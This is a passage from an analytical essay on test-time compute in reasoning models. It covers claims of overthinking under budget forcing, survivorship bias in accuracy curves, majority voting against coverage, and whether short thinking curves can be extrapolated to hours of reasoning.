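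This describes a mathematics test poorly, because a near miss earns nothing. A reasoning model that already solves 82 percent of the questions has most of its answers on target, and in the theoretical model extra scatter would then lower the reward from the start. The early gain more likely comes from fixing slips. Ringel and colleagues also saw a large gain on GSM8K when they made a small Llama model keep thinking.

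As evidence for the theory, Ghosal and colleagues measured the entropy of the model's final answers, which is zero if the model always gives the same answer and grows as its answers vary. On MATH-500, entropy rose from 0.02 to 3.0 as the chains grew to 16,109 tokens. But the model was still right 78 percent of the time at that length, so to reach 3.0 through wrong answers alone, it would have had to give more than a thousand different ones per question. The measure probably also picked up differences in wording, so it doesn't show how random the answers themselves became.

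### A peak on the AIME

In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) reported that larger models' accuracy on the AIME fell when they thought too long. They used budget forcing to shorten or extend the thinking of s1-32B and an R1-distilled model of the same size to match each of 32 budgets, from 500 to 16,000 tokens. The table gives accuracy in percent on the 60 problems of AIME 2024 and 2025.

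| Model | 500 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 | 8,000 | 12,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled, 32B | 28.2 | 37.8 | 46.5 | 50.2 | 53.8 | 55.8 | 54.9 |
| s1-32B | 24.8 | 33.2 | 41.8 | 44.5 | 47.1 | 47.6 | 45.8 |

Accuracy clearly rises and then flattens, but the fall afterward is small. The distilled model loses 0.9 points between 12,000 and 16,000 tokens, about half a problem, and s1 loses 1.8 points, about one problem. Zhou, Ling and colleagues give the 0.9-point loss a 95 percent interval of 0.4 to 1.4 points, but a single problem out of 60 is worth 1.7. They also describe their runs as deterministic. One deterministic run would solve a whole number of problems, but 55.8 percent of 60 is about 33.5, so the scores must be averages over something they don't describe.

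They also counted flips, meaning changes in the answer from one budget to the next. From 8,000 tokens onwards, they report 43 flips from wrong to right and 61 from right to wrong, so the number of problems solved should be 18 lower at 16,000 tokens than at 8,000. But their accuracy table shows a rise of 1.1 points over the same range, so either at least one of these results is wrong or they cover different runs.

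Analysts classified by hand 80 cases in which the model's answer changed from right to wrong. In 54, the model explicitly reconsidered the right answer and rejected it, in 16 it tried another method and made an error, and in 10 the text became repetitive. Because the analysts chose only cases of this kind, the sample can't be used to estimate how often models lose a right answer.

The best budget was 1,000 tokens on the easiest level of MATH-500 and 7,500 on the hardest. This agrees with the spread model, in which easier problems need fewer tokens. It is weaker evidence that longer thinking lowers accuracy, because the two easiest levels together contain only 133 problems. If accuracy levels off early and then varies by a problem or two, the highest of 32 scores could fall almost anywhere after that point.

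To check that forcing had not caused the decline, Zhou, Ling and colleagues also ran the distilled model without forcing on all 560 AIME and MATH-500 problems. They sorted the finished chains by length:

| Length of the finished chain | Chains | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Under 4,000 tokens | 89 | 71.9 |
| 4,000 to 8,000 | 159 | 58.5 |
| 8,000 to 12,000 | 198 | 51.0 |
| Over 12,000 | 114 | 44.7 |

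They took this as confirmation that the model overthinks in its natural behaviour, but sorting chains by length can't show that. The long chains were mostly on hard problems, so accuracy would fall with length even if every chain improved until its last token. They note themselves that the model writes more when it is uncertain.

The overall accuracy is also puzzlingly low. The paper's four rows average 55 percent, although 500 of the 560 problems come from MATH-500, where Muennighoff and colleagues list 94.3 percent for the 32B R1-distilled model. The paper doesn't explain the gap.

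### Answers lost at a larger limit

In *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026) compared four open models' answers to individual questions from GSM8K, MATH-500 and GPQA under seven limits on total output, from 64 to 4,096 tokens. They left out o1, R1 and QwQ because a limit on output may not control how long such models think. Even excluding responses that the limit cut off, between 3 and 19 percent of the questions, depending on the model and the test, went from right to wrong at some larger limit. In 1,193 pairs of runs, a model finished its answer both times but was right under the smaller limit and wrong under the larger one.

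The paper calls these pairs genuine overthinking, but its method makes that unlikely. An output limit normally cuts off text that gets too long, and the model has no information about the limit. The models also always picked the most likely next token, so a model that finishes an answer in 300 tokens under a limit of 512 should write the same 300 tokens under a limit of 4,096. When the second answer differs, the likely cause is small numerical variation between runs or between the companies hosting the model.

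The details fit the explanation that the changes were mostly random. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, supplied 712 of the 1,193 pairs and was the only one run through three hosting services. It had 550 pairs on GSM8K alone, yet its accuracy there fell by only 1.7 points, or about 22 questions, when the limit rose from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens. One question can supply several pairs, but most of the changes must still have cancelled out. Few questions went from right to wrong in more than one model, as one would expect from random changes. The study is better evidence of how much answers vary between runs than of the effect of longer thinking.

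### How accuracy can fall when no answer changes

Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, responded to this literature with a way to separate correct answers lost from a changing mix of chains. Many accuracy curves leave out finished chains. Models usually solve easy problems quickly, so at long budgets the curve mostly covers hard ones. The resulting fall in average accuracy among unfinished chains is a survivorship effect.

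In their example, the researcher forces an answer from each of four chains at the smaller budget, and three are right. Two of the right chains then finish, and the remaining two chains, one right and one wrong, continue without changing their answers.

| | Chain 1 | Chain 2 | Chain 3 | Chain 4 | Accuracy among running chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller budget | right | right | right | wrong | 75% |
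| Larger budget | finished, right | finished, right | right | wrong | 50% |

Accuracy among the chains still running falls by 25 points, although no answer has changed. Accuracy across all four chains is 75 percent at both budgets.

To divide any such change into its two sources, let A(T) be 1 if the answer forced from a chain at budget T is right and 0 if it is wrong. M(T) is the average of A(T) over the chains still running at T. For a larger budget T′,

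M(T′) − M(T) = W + C,

where

- W is the average of A(T′) − A(T) over the chains still running at T′
- C is the average of A(T) over the chains still running at T′, minus M(T).

The formula comes from adding and subtracting the accuracy, at the earlier budget, of the chains that last until T′. W compares the same chains at two budgets, so it measures how the extra thinking changed their accuracy. C measures the effect of other chains finishing. In the example, W is 0 and C is 50 − 75 = −25.

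Their data for the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model show this effect. At 2,048 tokens, 270 chains were still running, and 56.7 percent of them had the right answer. By 2,560 tokens, 48 had finished, and accuracy among the remaining 222 was 51.8 percent, 4.9 points lower. Those 222 chains had improved by 3.6 points since 2,048 tokens, but removing the 48 finished chains lowered the average by 8.5 points. These figures imply that about 46 of the 48 had been right at 2,048 tokens.

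### Results from the same chains

Zhou, Rong and Lin drew one chain per problem and let the model stop on its own, with a limit of 4,096 tokens in most runs. Every 512 tokens, they forced an answer from a copy of the chain while the original continued unchanged. The table gives the changes in percentage points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, except in the last row, which covers 4,096 to 16,384. The OlympiadBench row uses olympiad-level problems, and the other rows use the harder problems of MATH-500. Brackets show 95 percent intervals.

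| Model | Accuracy among running chains | Change within chains | Change of mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B | −8.3 | +8.5 [2.1, 14.5] | −16.8 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | −4.4 | +20.0 [12.6, 27.9] | −24.4 |
| R1-distilled Llama 8B | −9.3 | +16.6 [9.3, 24.1] | −25.9 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | −2.6 | +7.6 [1.6, 13.7] | −10.2 |
| Phi-4-mini 3.8B | −7.5 | +9.1 [1.8, 16.6] | −16.6 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | +7.1 | +8.7 [5.6, 11.9] | −1.7 |
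| R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B, OlympiadBench | −4.4 | +7.3 [3.1, 11.8] | −11.7 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B, up to 16,384 tokens | −28.6 | +7.9 [−4.4, 21.8] | −36.5 |

The change in accuracy within chains is positive in every row, and in three further runs with other numerical precisions or difficulty levels. Accuracy among the chains still running fell in all but one row, but each time the change in which chains were still running more than accounted for the fall. The evidence is weakest at long budgets, where the interval for the change within chains includes zero.

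A positive average can hide individual losses, so they measured those directly. They took every chain in which the 1.5B model had a right answer at a checkpoint up to 2,048 tokens and chose the first such checkpoint, regardless of how the chain ended. This gave 379 starting points, and they let the model continue from each one four times. The continuations were right 96.4 percent of the time. Since every starting answer was right, this is an average loss of 3.6 percentage points, with an interval of 2.2 to 5.2.

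The losses came mostly from a few problems. At 348 of the 379 points, all four continuations kept the right answer. Twelve of the 379 points came from chains that had originally ended wrong. Continuations from those 12 were right only 47.9 percent of the time, compared with 98.0 percent for the rest, and accounted for nearly half of the losses. On some problems, a small model seems prone to losing the right answer after reaching it.

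Stopping at a fixed budget would not necessarily raise accuracy, despite the 3.6-point loss, because it would also stop chains that would have gone on to find the answer. In a larger run of eight chains for each of 367 problems, 100 of the 2,936 chains had a right answer by 2,048 tokens but ended wrong. Another 249 had no right answer at any checkpoint up to 2,048 tokens but ended right. Stopping every chain at that point would have gained 100 right answers and lost 249.

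To measure how much early stopping could gain at best, Zhou, Rong and Lin gave a program the answer key and let it stop each chain at its best checkpoint. Accuracy rose by 1.8 points for the 1.5B model and 2.5 points for the 7B model. Each gain is two more correct chains, out of 110 and 80 respectively, so the exact figures are uncertain. Perfect stopping also used 39 percent fewer tokens, which is a better reason to stop early than the accuracy gain. None of the 44 practical rules they tried on the 1.5B model both improved accuracy and used fewer tokens.

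### Why a forecast of success can't say when to stop

Many early-stopping methods use a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal state, to predict whether a chain of thought will end with the right answer. Zhou, Rong and Lin argue that this prediction alone isn't enough to decide whether to stop. Stopping changes expected accuracy by the probability that the current answer is right, which they call the commitment, minus the probability that the final answer will be right, which they call the verdict.

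Suppose two chains of thought each have a 50 percent chance of ending with the right answer if they continue. The first chain's current answer has a 75 percent chance of being right, and the second's has a 25 percent chance. Stopping now would raise the chance of a right answer by 25 percentage points for the first chain and lower it by 25 for the second. A probe that predicts only the final result would give both chains the same score.

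An exact forecast of the final result doesn't drift downwards on average as overthinking approaches, because it already accounts for everything that might happen on the way. Its expected next value equals its current one, which makes it a martingale. A stable forecast therefore doesn't show that further thinking is harmless, because the forecast would be just as stable, on average, for a chain of thought about to lose its correct answer.

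Zhou, Rong and Lin also showed that an answer forced partway through a chain can be wrong even when the model would have corrected itself by continuing. At 90 points where the 1.5B model had the right answer, they inserted a sentence, starting with "Wait", that claimed an error and proposed a wrong answer. When they forced an answer immediately afterwards, it was right in only 32.2 percent of cases. When they let the model continue freely, it ended right 93.6 percent of the time, compared with 94.4 percent without the inserted sentence. Such temporary errors are a problem for studies that count flips between neighbouring budgets. In the main run on the 1.5B model, 40 of 367 chains went from right to wrong at some checkpoint, but most of the 40 recovered before the end.

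### Short chains that started well

Selecting reasoning chains by length can also make longer thinking look harmful on a single problem. Muennighoff and colleagues, for example, used rejection sampling with s1-32B, redrawing chains until one fit the token limit. On AIME 2024, with limits from 3,500 to 16,000 tokens, accuracy was higher at the shorter limits, and the best score was 40 percent. They found the opposite trend with budget forcing.

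They inspected a question that the model got right with a limit of 4,000 tokens and wrong with a limit of 8,000. The short chain went directly to the right method, while the longer one backtracked many times. They suggest that chains tend to be short when the model was on the right track from the start.

Suppose that on one problem a model finds the right method immediately in half its attempts, finishes those in 3,000 tokens and gets 90 percent of them right. In the other half it starts badly, takes 10,000 tokens and is right 30 percent of the time. Rejection sampling keeps only the attempts that finish within a token limit. With a limit of 4,000 it keeps only the good starts and scores 90 percent, while with a limit of 16,000 it keeps every attempt and scores 60 percent. But stopping the bad attempts at 4,000 tokens would not fix them, and would probably lower their accuracy below 30 percent.

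Unlike the survivorship effect, this bias remains when researchers compare chains only within one problem. Using rejection sampling to exploit the advantage of short chains also takes a lot of compute. Getting one chain within a 3,500-token limit took 655 attempts on average, which would total more than two million tokens even if each attempt had stopped at the limit.

### Which falls remain

Selection is enough to explain the decline that Zhou, Ling and colleagues found in unforced chains. Zhou, Rong and Lin made the same kind of chart for their own models and found that accuracy fell by about 9 points for every 512 extra tokens. Sorting the problems by difficulty level reduced this slope only a little. But when they excluded chains that hit the token limit, the slope shrank to 2.4 points for the 1.5B model and 1.1 for the 7B model. Most of the decline came from unfinished chains, which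 fill the longest groups in the chart.

The decline under repeated "Wait"s is different, because every chain stays in the average. C in the formula is therefore zero, and the whole fall from 87.3 to 70.3 percent on GSM8K comes from changed answers to the same questions. Zhou, Rong and Lin don't test this case in their reply, since they let the model decide when to stop. Both teams used the same 1.5B model and MATH-500, so the choice of model probably doesn't explain their different results. A more likely reason is how far the model had to go past its usual length, which on GSM8K was 15,980 tokens, about 40 times what it used when it stopped by itself.

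Forcing a model to keep thinking may also change what it writes. If each "Wait" corrected a fixed share r of the wrong answers and spoiled a fixed share w of the right ones, accuracy would move towards r/(r + w) and could not rise and then fall. Ghosal and colleagues found that it did rise and then fall, so the early "Wait"s must have corrected more answers than they spoiled, and the later ones must have spoiled more than they corrected. One possible cause is the repetitive loops that Muennighoff and colleagues saw in s1. Zhou, Rong and Lin found that inserting a single misleading "Wait" did little damage, but they did not repeat it or stop the model from finishing.

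Accuracy can therefore fall when software keeps a model thinking far beyond the point where it would have stopped. There is much less evidence that a model overthinks by a comparable amount when it chooses its own length. The small fall on the AIME between 12,000 and 16,000 tokens also came from forced chains. It was only half a problem, which would be too little to settle the question even if that paper had no inconsistencies.

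The reply also has limits. Its models have at most 8 billion parameters, and its main results come from MATH-500 and OlympiadBench, not the AIME. Only one experiment reached 16,384 tokens, while gpt-oss-20b averages more than 20,000 thinking tokens on an AIME problem. The measured loss rate also depends on how often the researchers force an answer. Among 240 chains, they found five that had been right early and ended wrong when they used checkpoints every 512 tokens, and seven when they used checkpoints every 256 tokens.

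Zhou, Rong and Lin tested the 1.5B model on AIME 2024, with four chains per problem. Of the 120 chains, 88 percent hit the limit of 4,096 tokens. None lost a right answer, but only 12 ever had one early enough to lose, so the true rate of loss could be as high as 25 percent. A better test would use a stronger model that solves most AIME problems, let its chains run to 100,000 tokens or more, and force answers from copies of them along the way. Researchers have already collected such forced answers on chains of up to 128,000 tokens, and the same formula would separate lost answers from the change of mix.

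## Is it better to think once for longer or to answer many times?

Budget forcing is a form of sequential scaling, because it spends extra compute on one chain of thought. In parallel scaling, the model attempts the same problem several times and a rule picks one of the answers. Published scores often combine the two.

OpenAI reported three scores for o1 on AIME 2024, all at the model's longest thinking setting. With one attempt per problem, o1 solved 74 percent. Taking the most common answer among 64 attempts raised the score to 83 percent, and using a learned scoring function to choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93 percent. OpenAI's post does not describe how the scoring function worked.

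Making 64 attempts takes six doublings of compute, so the vote raised accuracy by about 1.5 points per doubling. With 1,000 attempts, the gain was about 1.9 points per doubling. Ord estimated from the o1 chart that longer thinking gained about nine. The comparison somewhat favors longer thinking because the vote started from 74 percent, where fewer problems remained to be solved. OpenAI also didn't show how accurate a chain 64 times as long would have been.

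Comparing one model's score from many attempts with another's score from a single attempt can change which model seems better. When xAI announced Grok 3 in early 2025, it reported 93.3 percent on AIME 2025 for the full model and 90.8 for the smaller Grok 3 mini. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* (2025) pointed out that both scores came from voting among 64 attempts. With a single attempt per problem, both models scored below OpenAI's o3-mini at high effort, according to Tech Edition (2025). Igor Babushkin of xAI replied that OpenAI had presented its own results misleadingly too.

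### Finding the answer and choosing it

If each attempt has a probability p of being right, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Expected coverage is the chance that at least one of a model's answers to a problem is correct, averaged over a test. It equals the score of a selector that always recognises the right answer. A vote can return only the most common answer, so it misses a right answer that appears less often than a wrong one.

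Take a problem on which 30 percent of a model's attempts give the right answer, 40 percent give one particular wrong answer, and the rest give many different wrong answers that rarely repeat. If a coin toss settles ties, the chances in percent are:

| Attempts | At least one is right | The vote is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 8 | 94 | 37 |
| 64 | over 99.9 | 17 |
| 256 | over 99.9 | 3 |

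Even when a wrong answer is more probable than the right one, a vote among eight attempts can do slightly better than a single attempt, because it discards most of the answers that don't repeat. With more attempts, each answer's share of the votes approaches its true probability, so the wrong answer almost certainly wins. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) uses the law of large numbers to prove that, in this case, the chance that the vote succeeds tends to zero as the number of attempts grows.

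Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, extend this to a whole test. As the number of attempts grows, coverage approaches the share of problems that the model has any chance of solving, while the vote's accuracy approaches the share on which the right answer is the model's most common one. How far voting can move the score depends on ρ, the correlation between attempts. It is 0 if every problem is equally hard for the model and 1 if the model always solves some problems and always fails the others. When each problem has only two possible answers, voting changes an average accuracy of p by at most

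2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ).

At 74 percent accuracy, this limit is 38 points if ρ is 0 and 4 if ρ is 0.9. AIME problems have many possible answers, so the formula is only a rough guide for them. N correlated votes are equivalent to N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) calculates that eight attempts are equivalent to 2.6 independent votes when ρ is 0.3. At that ρ, no number of attempts is equivalent to more than 3.3.

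Guessing can also inflate coverage on the AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A model that guessed at random 1,000 times would have a 63 percent chance of hitting the right answer at least once. Coverage over a handful of attempts is some evidence of a model's ability, but coverage over thousands may not be.

### How often the right answer is there

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) compared how often a model's attempts at school mathematics problems include a correct answer (coverage) with how often that answer can be picked out (selection). Two Llama 3 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, each made 10,000 attempts at each of 128 GSM8K problems and 128 MATH problems. Coverage passed 95 percent, and for the smaller model on MATH it rose from 82.9 percent with 100 attempts to 98.4 percent with 10,000.

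To choose an answer, the researchers tried a majority vote, a reward model (a separate model trained to score responses) and a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. Over the same hundredfold increase in attempts, the best result rose only from 40.5 to 41.4 percent. The plateau begins at about 100 attempts according to the paper's main text, but at several hundred according to its abstract.

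Lucky guesses don't explain the high coverage. Brown and colleagues read 105 of the smaller model's chains of thought that had reached the right answer on GSM8K. More than 90 percent followed valid steps, so a better selector would have had valid solutions to choose from. They also found that coverage curves for models from the same family had nearly the same S-shape on a logarithmic axis, with the stronger models' curves further to the left. The spread model predicts the same pattern for thinking tokens.

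The results are different on harder problems. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports 32 runs of GPT-5 at medium effort on 290 unpublished problems, many of them far harder than the AIME. One run solved 29 percent of the problems, and 46 percent were solved in at least one of the 32 runs. Going from one run to two added 5.4 points, but going from 16 to 32 added only 1.5, which suggests that the total would stay below 50 percent even with many more runs. To check this, Epoch AI had the model try ten of the unsolved problems 100 more times each, and it solved none.

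GPT-5 may still be able to solve the ten problems despite these failures. Epoch AI gives the example of a solution with ten steps, each of which the model gets right half the time. The model would then succeed about once in 1,000 attempts, and there would be an 88 percent chance that 132 attempts all fail. The model can occasionally solve a problem like this, but a vote or a modest number of retries would probably not reveal it.

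The most direct evidence for current contests comes from *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (Ma and Zhang, 2026), which used 30 questions from each of five contests, including AIME 2026, and three open reasoning models, including gpt-oss-20b. A majority vote among 16 attempts was right in 78.4 percent of cases, and at least one attempt was right in 87.7 percent. When the vote was wrong, the right answer appeared among the attempts 43 percent of the time, with an interval from 32 to 56. Choosing the right answer whenever it appeared would therefore have added 9 percentage points. In the remaining 12 percent of cases, all 16 attempts were wrong.

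More attempts by the same model hardly helped. Ma and Zhang drew eight further responses and changed the voted answer only if at least five of the eight agreed on a different one. This almost never happened, and when they required seven, it never did. When the original vote was wrong, the new responses usually did not agree on any answer. Programs written and run by the models did better. When six of the eight programs agreed, they corrected 2.6 answers per 100 cases and made no correct answers wrong. Adding eight responses from a stronger model helped a weaker one, but the combination did no better than a vote among the stronger model's eight responses alone.

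### The same tokens, spent two ways

Suppose a reasoning model can use 32,768 thinking tokens on a problem, either in one chain or in eight chains of 4,096 each. For the spread model, suppose also that the number of tokens needed varies by one doubling between attempts at the same problem, as in the earlier example. The table gives the chances of success in percent.

| Median need of the problem | One chain of 32,768 | Each chain of 4,096 | At least one of eight |
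|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 tokens | 99.9 | 50 | 99.6 |
| 8,192 tokens | 98 | 16 | 75 |
| 16,384 tokens | 84 | 2 | 17 |

For the easiest of the three problems, thinking once for longer and answering many times work equally well, as long as there is a way to recognise the right answer. For the hardest, eight short chains are a poor substitute for one long one, because an attempt that needs 16,384 tokens can't succeed with 4,096.

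The example assumes that the model uses its whole budget and that extra tokens always bring it closer to a solution, but a model may stop long before the limit or commit early to a wrong approach that a fresh attempt would avoid. Repeated attempts have an advantage in both situations.

An experiment with a fixed amount of computing time agrees with the table. *Model Capability Dominates* tested gpt-oss-20b in AIMO 3, a competition in which AI systems solve olympiad-style problems under a time limit. The model scored 31.0 with eight attempts per problem but 26 with 32 attempts, because each attempt had less time. Changes to the prompt moved scores by about two points either way, so the drop is probably more than noise, though the result comes from one model in one contest.

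Muennighoff and colleagues compared the two approaches with s1-32B on AIME 2024. For the longer chain, they used prompts that allowed up to 32, 64, 256 or 512 steps. For the parallel methods, they drew 16 trajectories per problem and either took a vote or used REBASE, a tree search in which a reward model scores partial solutions and the promising ones get more of the remaining computation. REBASE followed by a vote scaled better than plain voting or the longer chain.

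This result is weak evidence about longer thinking in general, because the longer chain relied on step limits in the prompt. These limits controlled s1's length poorly, and at the top setting many responses overflowed the context window. The token count for REBASE also leaves out the computation done by its 34-billion-parameter reward model.

In the same paper, Muennighoff and colleagues had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, s1's base model, attempt each problem up to 64 times and took a vote over its answers. Its accuracy never matched s1's, which they took as support for their view that sequential scaling (one longer chain) works better than parallel scaling (many attempts). But s1 had also had extra training, so the gap reflects both that training and longer thinking.

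Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Think Deep, Think Fast*, tested methods that need no separately trained scorer on MATH-500, AIME 2024 and GPQA. They drew 100 attempts per question from reasoning models and 256 from ordinary ones. For reasoning models, a simple vote matched or beat most of the more elaborate methods, including having the model grade its own answers or revise them in sequence. The gains over a single attempt were small for every method. Among the ordinary models, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct was an exception, doing better with revision than with voting on all three tests. They ran the compute-heavy revision methods only once, so those results are noisy.

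Even with all its attempts, the ordinary Llama model was less accurate than the version distilled from R1, which writes long chains of thought. Cutting the distilled model's thinking short sharply reduced its accuracy, and the most extreme cuts brought it below the ordinary model. These results suggest that many brief answers don't replace a long chain of thought on hard problems, although here, too, the two models differ in training.

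Wang and colleagues also found that, among 100 attempts at the same question, the shorter ones were more often right, especially on AIME problems. This is the same selection effect seen in s1's rejection sampling, so it doesn't mean that cutting a chain short would help. But chain length can help in choosing between finished answers, and Wang and colleagues suggest giving shorter chains more weight in the vote. OpenAI did the reverse with o3 at the informatics olympiad, submitting the solutions that had used the most compute.

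A third way to use tokens is to have a model answer again with its earlier answers in view, but this seems to waste many of the tokens. In *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-14B, a distilled R1 model and Gemini 2.5 Flash answer AIME 2025 problems this way up to eight times in a row. Voting among the same number of independent answers did better, much as fresh attempts had beaten self-revision for QwQ.

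Gu and colleagues then looked for the cause. Voting among the successive answers did not close the gap. Input length did not explain it either, since adding up to 32,000 tokens of unrelated code to the prompt left accuracy on programming problems unchanged. The most likely cause was a lack of exploration. In one chain of answers, Qwen3-14B gave 147 for a problem whose answer is 735, then gave 147 again in the next round with nearly the same argument.

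On programming problems, the models also thought much less once they could see an earlier answer, in some cases for under 2,000 tokens on average. The comparison matched the number of answers, not the number of tokens, so it understates what the successive answers achieved per token. It also doesn't test a single chain that is longer from the start.

The evidence favours longer thinking while the model still uses the extra tokens, and repeated attempts once it no longer does. None of these experiments compared the two methods on a strong 2026 model with the same total number of tokens, so the point at which repeated attempts become better is unknown.

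### What this means for reading a curve

The total number of tokens does not determine the waiting time. At 100 tokens a second, one chain of 32,768 tokens takes about five and a half minutes. Eight chains of 4,096 tokens use the same total but take about 41 seconds if they run at the same time. Researchers studying parallel reasoning therefore report two numbers. *Parallel-Probe* (2026) uses total tokens to measure computation and the number of tokens in the longest sequence to measure waiting time. *Parason* (2026) divides the total by the length of the longest sequence to get an acceleration ratio, which is 8 for the eight chains.

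*Parason* trains a model with 8 billion parameters to split its reasoning into parallel branches, and reports accuracy on AIME 2024 against the length of the longest path. With that path limited to 2,048 tokens, the best version reached 34.7 percent, compared with 16.8 percent for a version without the final stage of reinforcement learning. Reading 2,048 as the total would overestimate what the model can do with that many tokens, because the other branches use additional tokens.

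Even when adding votes no longer raises accuracy, lengthening each chain still might. Voting accuracy levels off at the share of problems on which the right answer is the most common one for chains of that length, and longer chains can change which answer is most common. In the earlier example, the right answer came up in 30 percent of attempts and a wrong one in 40 percent. If doubling the thinking budget changed these figures to 45 and 30 percent, a large vote would go from almost always failing to almost always succeeding. Adding attempts at the original length would not have produced this gain. Zhang and Chen's voting plateau for o1-mini therefore doesn't establish that longer chains would not help.

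Voting can still raise accuracy when longer thinking no longer does. If a model's accuracy stops rising with thinking time because of occasional slips, voting across several answers removes most of them. On AIME 2026, voting might therefore raise Kimi K3's score more than that of GLM-5.2, whose failures seemed to be concentrated on a few problems.

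## Can curves measured over minutes predict hours of thinking?

Many of the single-chain curves end at about 16,000 tokens, which is less than three minutes of thinking at the 100 tokens a second assumed earlier. Real speeds depend on the model and the company running it. Moon's median figures for Claude Sonnet 5, a wait of 16.7 seconds and about 3,400 thinking tokens, suggest a speed closer to 200 tokens a second. The table shows how far beyond 16,384 tokens an hour of unbroken thinking would go at three speeds. The last two columns do the same for 4.5 hours, the length of one session of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO).

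| Tokens a second | Time for 16,384 tokens | Tokens in an hour | Doublings past 16,384 | Tokens in 4.5 hours | Doublings past 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.5 minutes | 180,000 | 3.5 | 810,000 | 5.6 |
| 100 | 2.7 minutes | 360,000 | 4.5 | 1.62 million | 6.6 |
| 200 | 1.4 minutes | 720,000 | 5.5 | 3.24 million | 7.6 |

Doubling the assumed token speed extends the extrapolation by only one doubling, so the choice of speed matters less than one might expect. OpenAI's o1 chart covered 6.6 doublings. At 100 tokens a second, a forecast for an olympiad session assumes that accuracy stays predictable over another 6.6.

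On the AIME, a straight line can't be extended from minutes to hours because it soon passes 100 percent. Suppose a model scores 74 percent, as o1 did, after 16,384 tokens and gains 10 points each time the tokens double, slightly more than Ord read off OpenAI's chart. The starting token count is an assumption, because OpenAI didn't publish o1's. The line reaches 100 percent after another 2.6 doublings, at about 99,000 tokens, which takes 17 minutes at 100 tokens a second and 33 minutes at 50. After an hour at 100 tokens a second, the line would give a score of 119 percent. The AIME therefore can't be used to measure what an hour of thinking adds, and six of the eight models that Sun and colleagues tested already score above 94 percent on the 2026 exams.

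### The argument from harder problems

A forecast about hours makes more sense for harder problems. In the spread model, a harder set has the same curve, shifted to the right, so a reasoning model whose accuracy levels off within minutes on the AIME might keep improving for hours on olympiad or research problems.

If the median problem in a set needed 262,144 tokens, 64 times as many as in the earlier AIME example, and the spread were still two doublings, the model would score 2 percent after three minutes, 16 percent after 11 minutes, 50 percent after 44 minutes and 84 percent after nearly three hours.

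But a researcher who tested this model only at three minutes could not predict the rise. The model would solve none of 30 such problems about half the time, and it would also solve none if the problems were completely beyond it. The AIME curve suggests what shape to expect, but it doesn't show when accuracy on a harder set starts to rise, over what range of thinking times it rises, or whether it rises at all.

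The forecast therefore depends on assumptions that a short curve can't check:

- The chain of thought stays coherent for hundreds of thousands of tokens.
- The chain fits into the model's context window, or the model can work without having all of it in view.
- The model's training included attempts of similar length, or its skill carries over from shorter ones.
- The problems need more time, and not ideas that the model lacks.

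### Can a chain of thought run for an hour?

RL usually caps the length of each practice attempt, and models often reason badly far beyond that cap. *Reasoning Cache* cites earlier work in which chains that continued past the training length became repetitive and verbose. With some training methods, models kept improving up to three or four times the training length, after which the gains usually stopped. If that ratio held, a model would need practice attempts of at least 90,000 tokens to make use of an hour of thinking, and at least 405,000 for an olympiad session.

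Academic groups have trained at much shorter lengths. *Reasoning Cache* reports that 32,000 tokens was the longest output its researchers could reliably use in ordinary RL on a 4-billion-parameter model. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the same size to write olympiad proofs and capped its attempts at 50,000 tokens, because 95 percent of the original model's responses fit within that limit. They say that simply raising the cap soon becomes impractical because the training signal gets too noisy. One reward at the end of a very long attempt gives little information about which steps deserved it. Large developers don't publish their caps, so their models may have trained on much longer attempts.

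An hour-long chain of thought may also exceed a model's token limit. Sun and colleagues allowed 128,000 output tokens per attempt, which a model generating 100 tokens a second would use up in about 21 minutes. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) describes a procedure for QED-Nano that produces about 1.5 million tokens for one problem, several times more than any context its researchers could train on.

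Raising the token limit doesn't make a model think longer if it stops early. *IMProofBench* (2025), a test of research-level proof writing, allows 300,000 tokens for each main question, or 50 minutes at 100 tokens a second. Models almost always use far fewer. They may stop because more thinking would be useless, or only because they were trained to finish sooner, and we can't find out which by raising the limit.

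### Curves beyond 100,000 tokens

*Reasoning Cache* avoids the limits on length by having the model work from summaries. The model thinks for up to 16,000 tokens, writes a summary of at most 2,048 tokens, discards the original reasoning, and starts again with only the problem and the summary. Each round stays within a familiar length, but the total can grow as long as the user likes. Showing the model its full previous response instead of a summary gave lower accuracy at every budget. Very short summaries also gave lower accuracy than summaries of two paragraphs or more.

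Token use grew in proportion to the budget, so these curves avoid the problem of models leaving part of their budget unused. All the table's results are for the same model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, without extra training. HMMT, here in its November 2025 edition, is a tournament for secondary-school students run by Harvard and MIT. IMO-AnswerBench consists of 400 olympiad problems with short answers, which Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, adapted from past contests.

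| Test | Score at 16,000 tokens | Larger budget | Score at larger budget | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT | 39.8 | 192,000 | 56.7 | 4.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 46.0 | 192,000 | 59.4 | 3.7 |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 40.9 | 256,000 | 46.3 | 1.4 |

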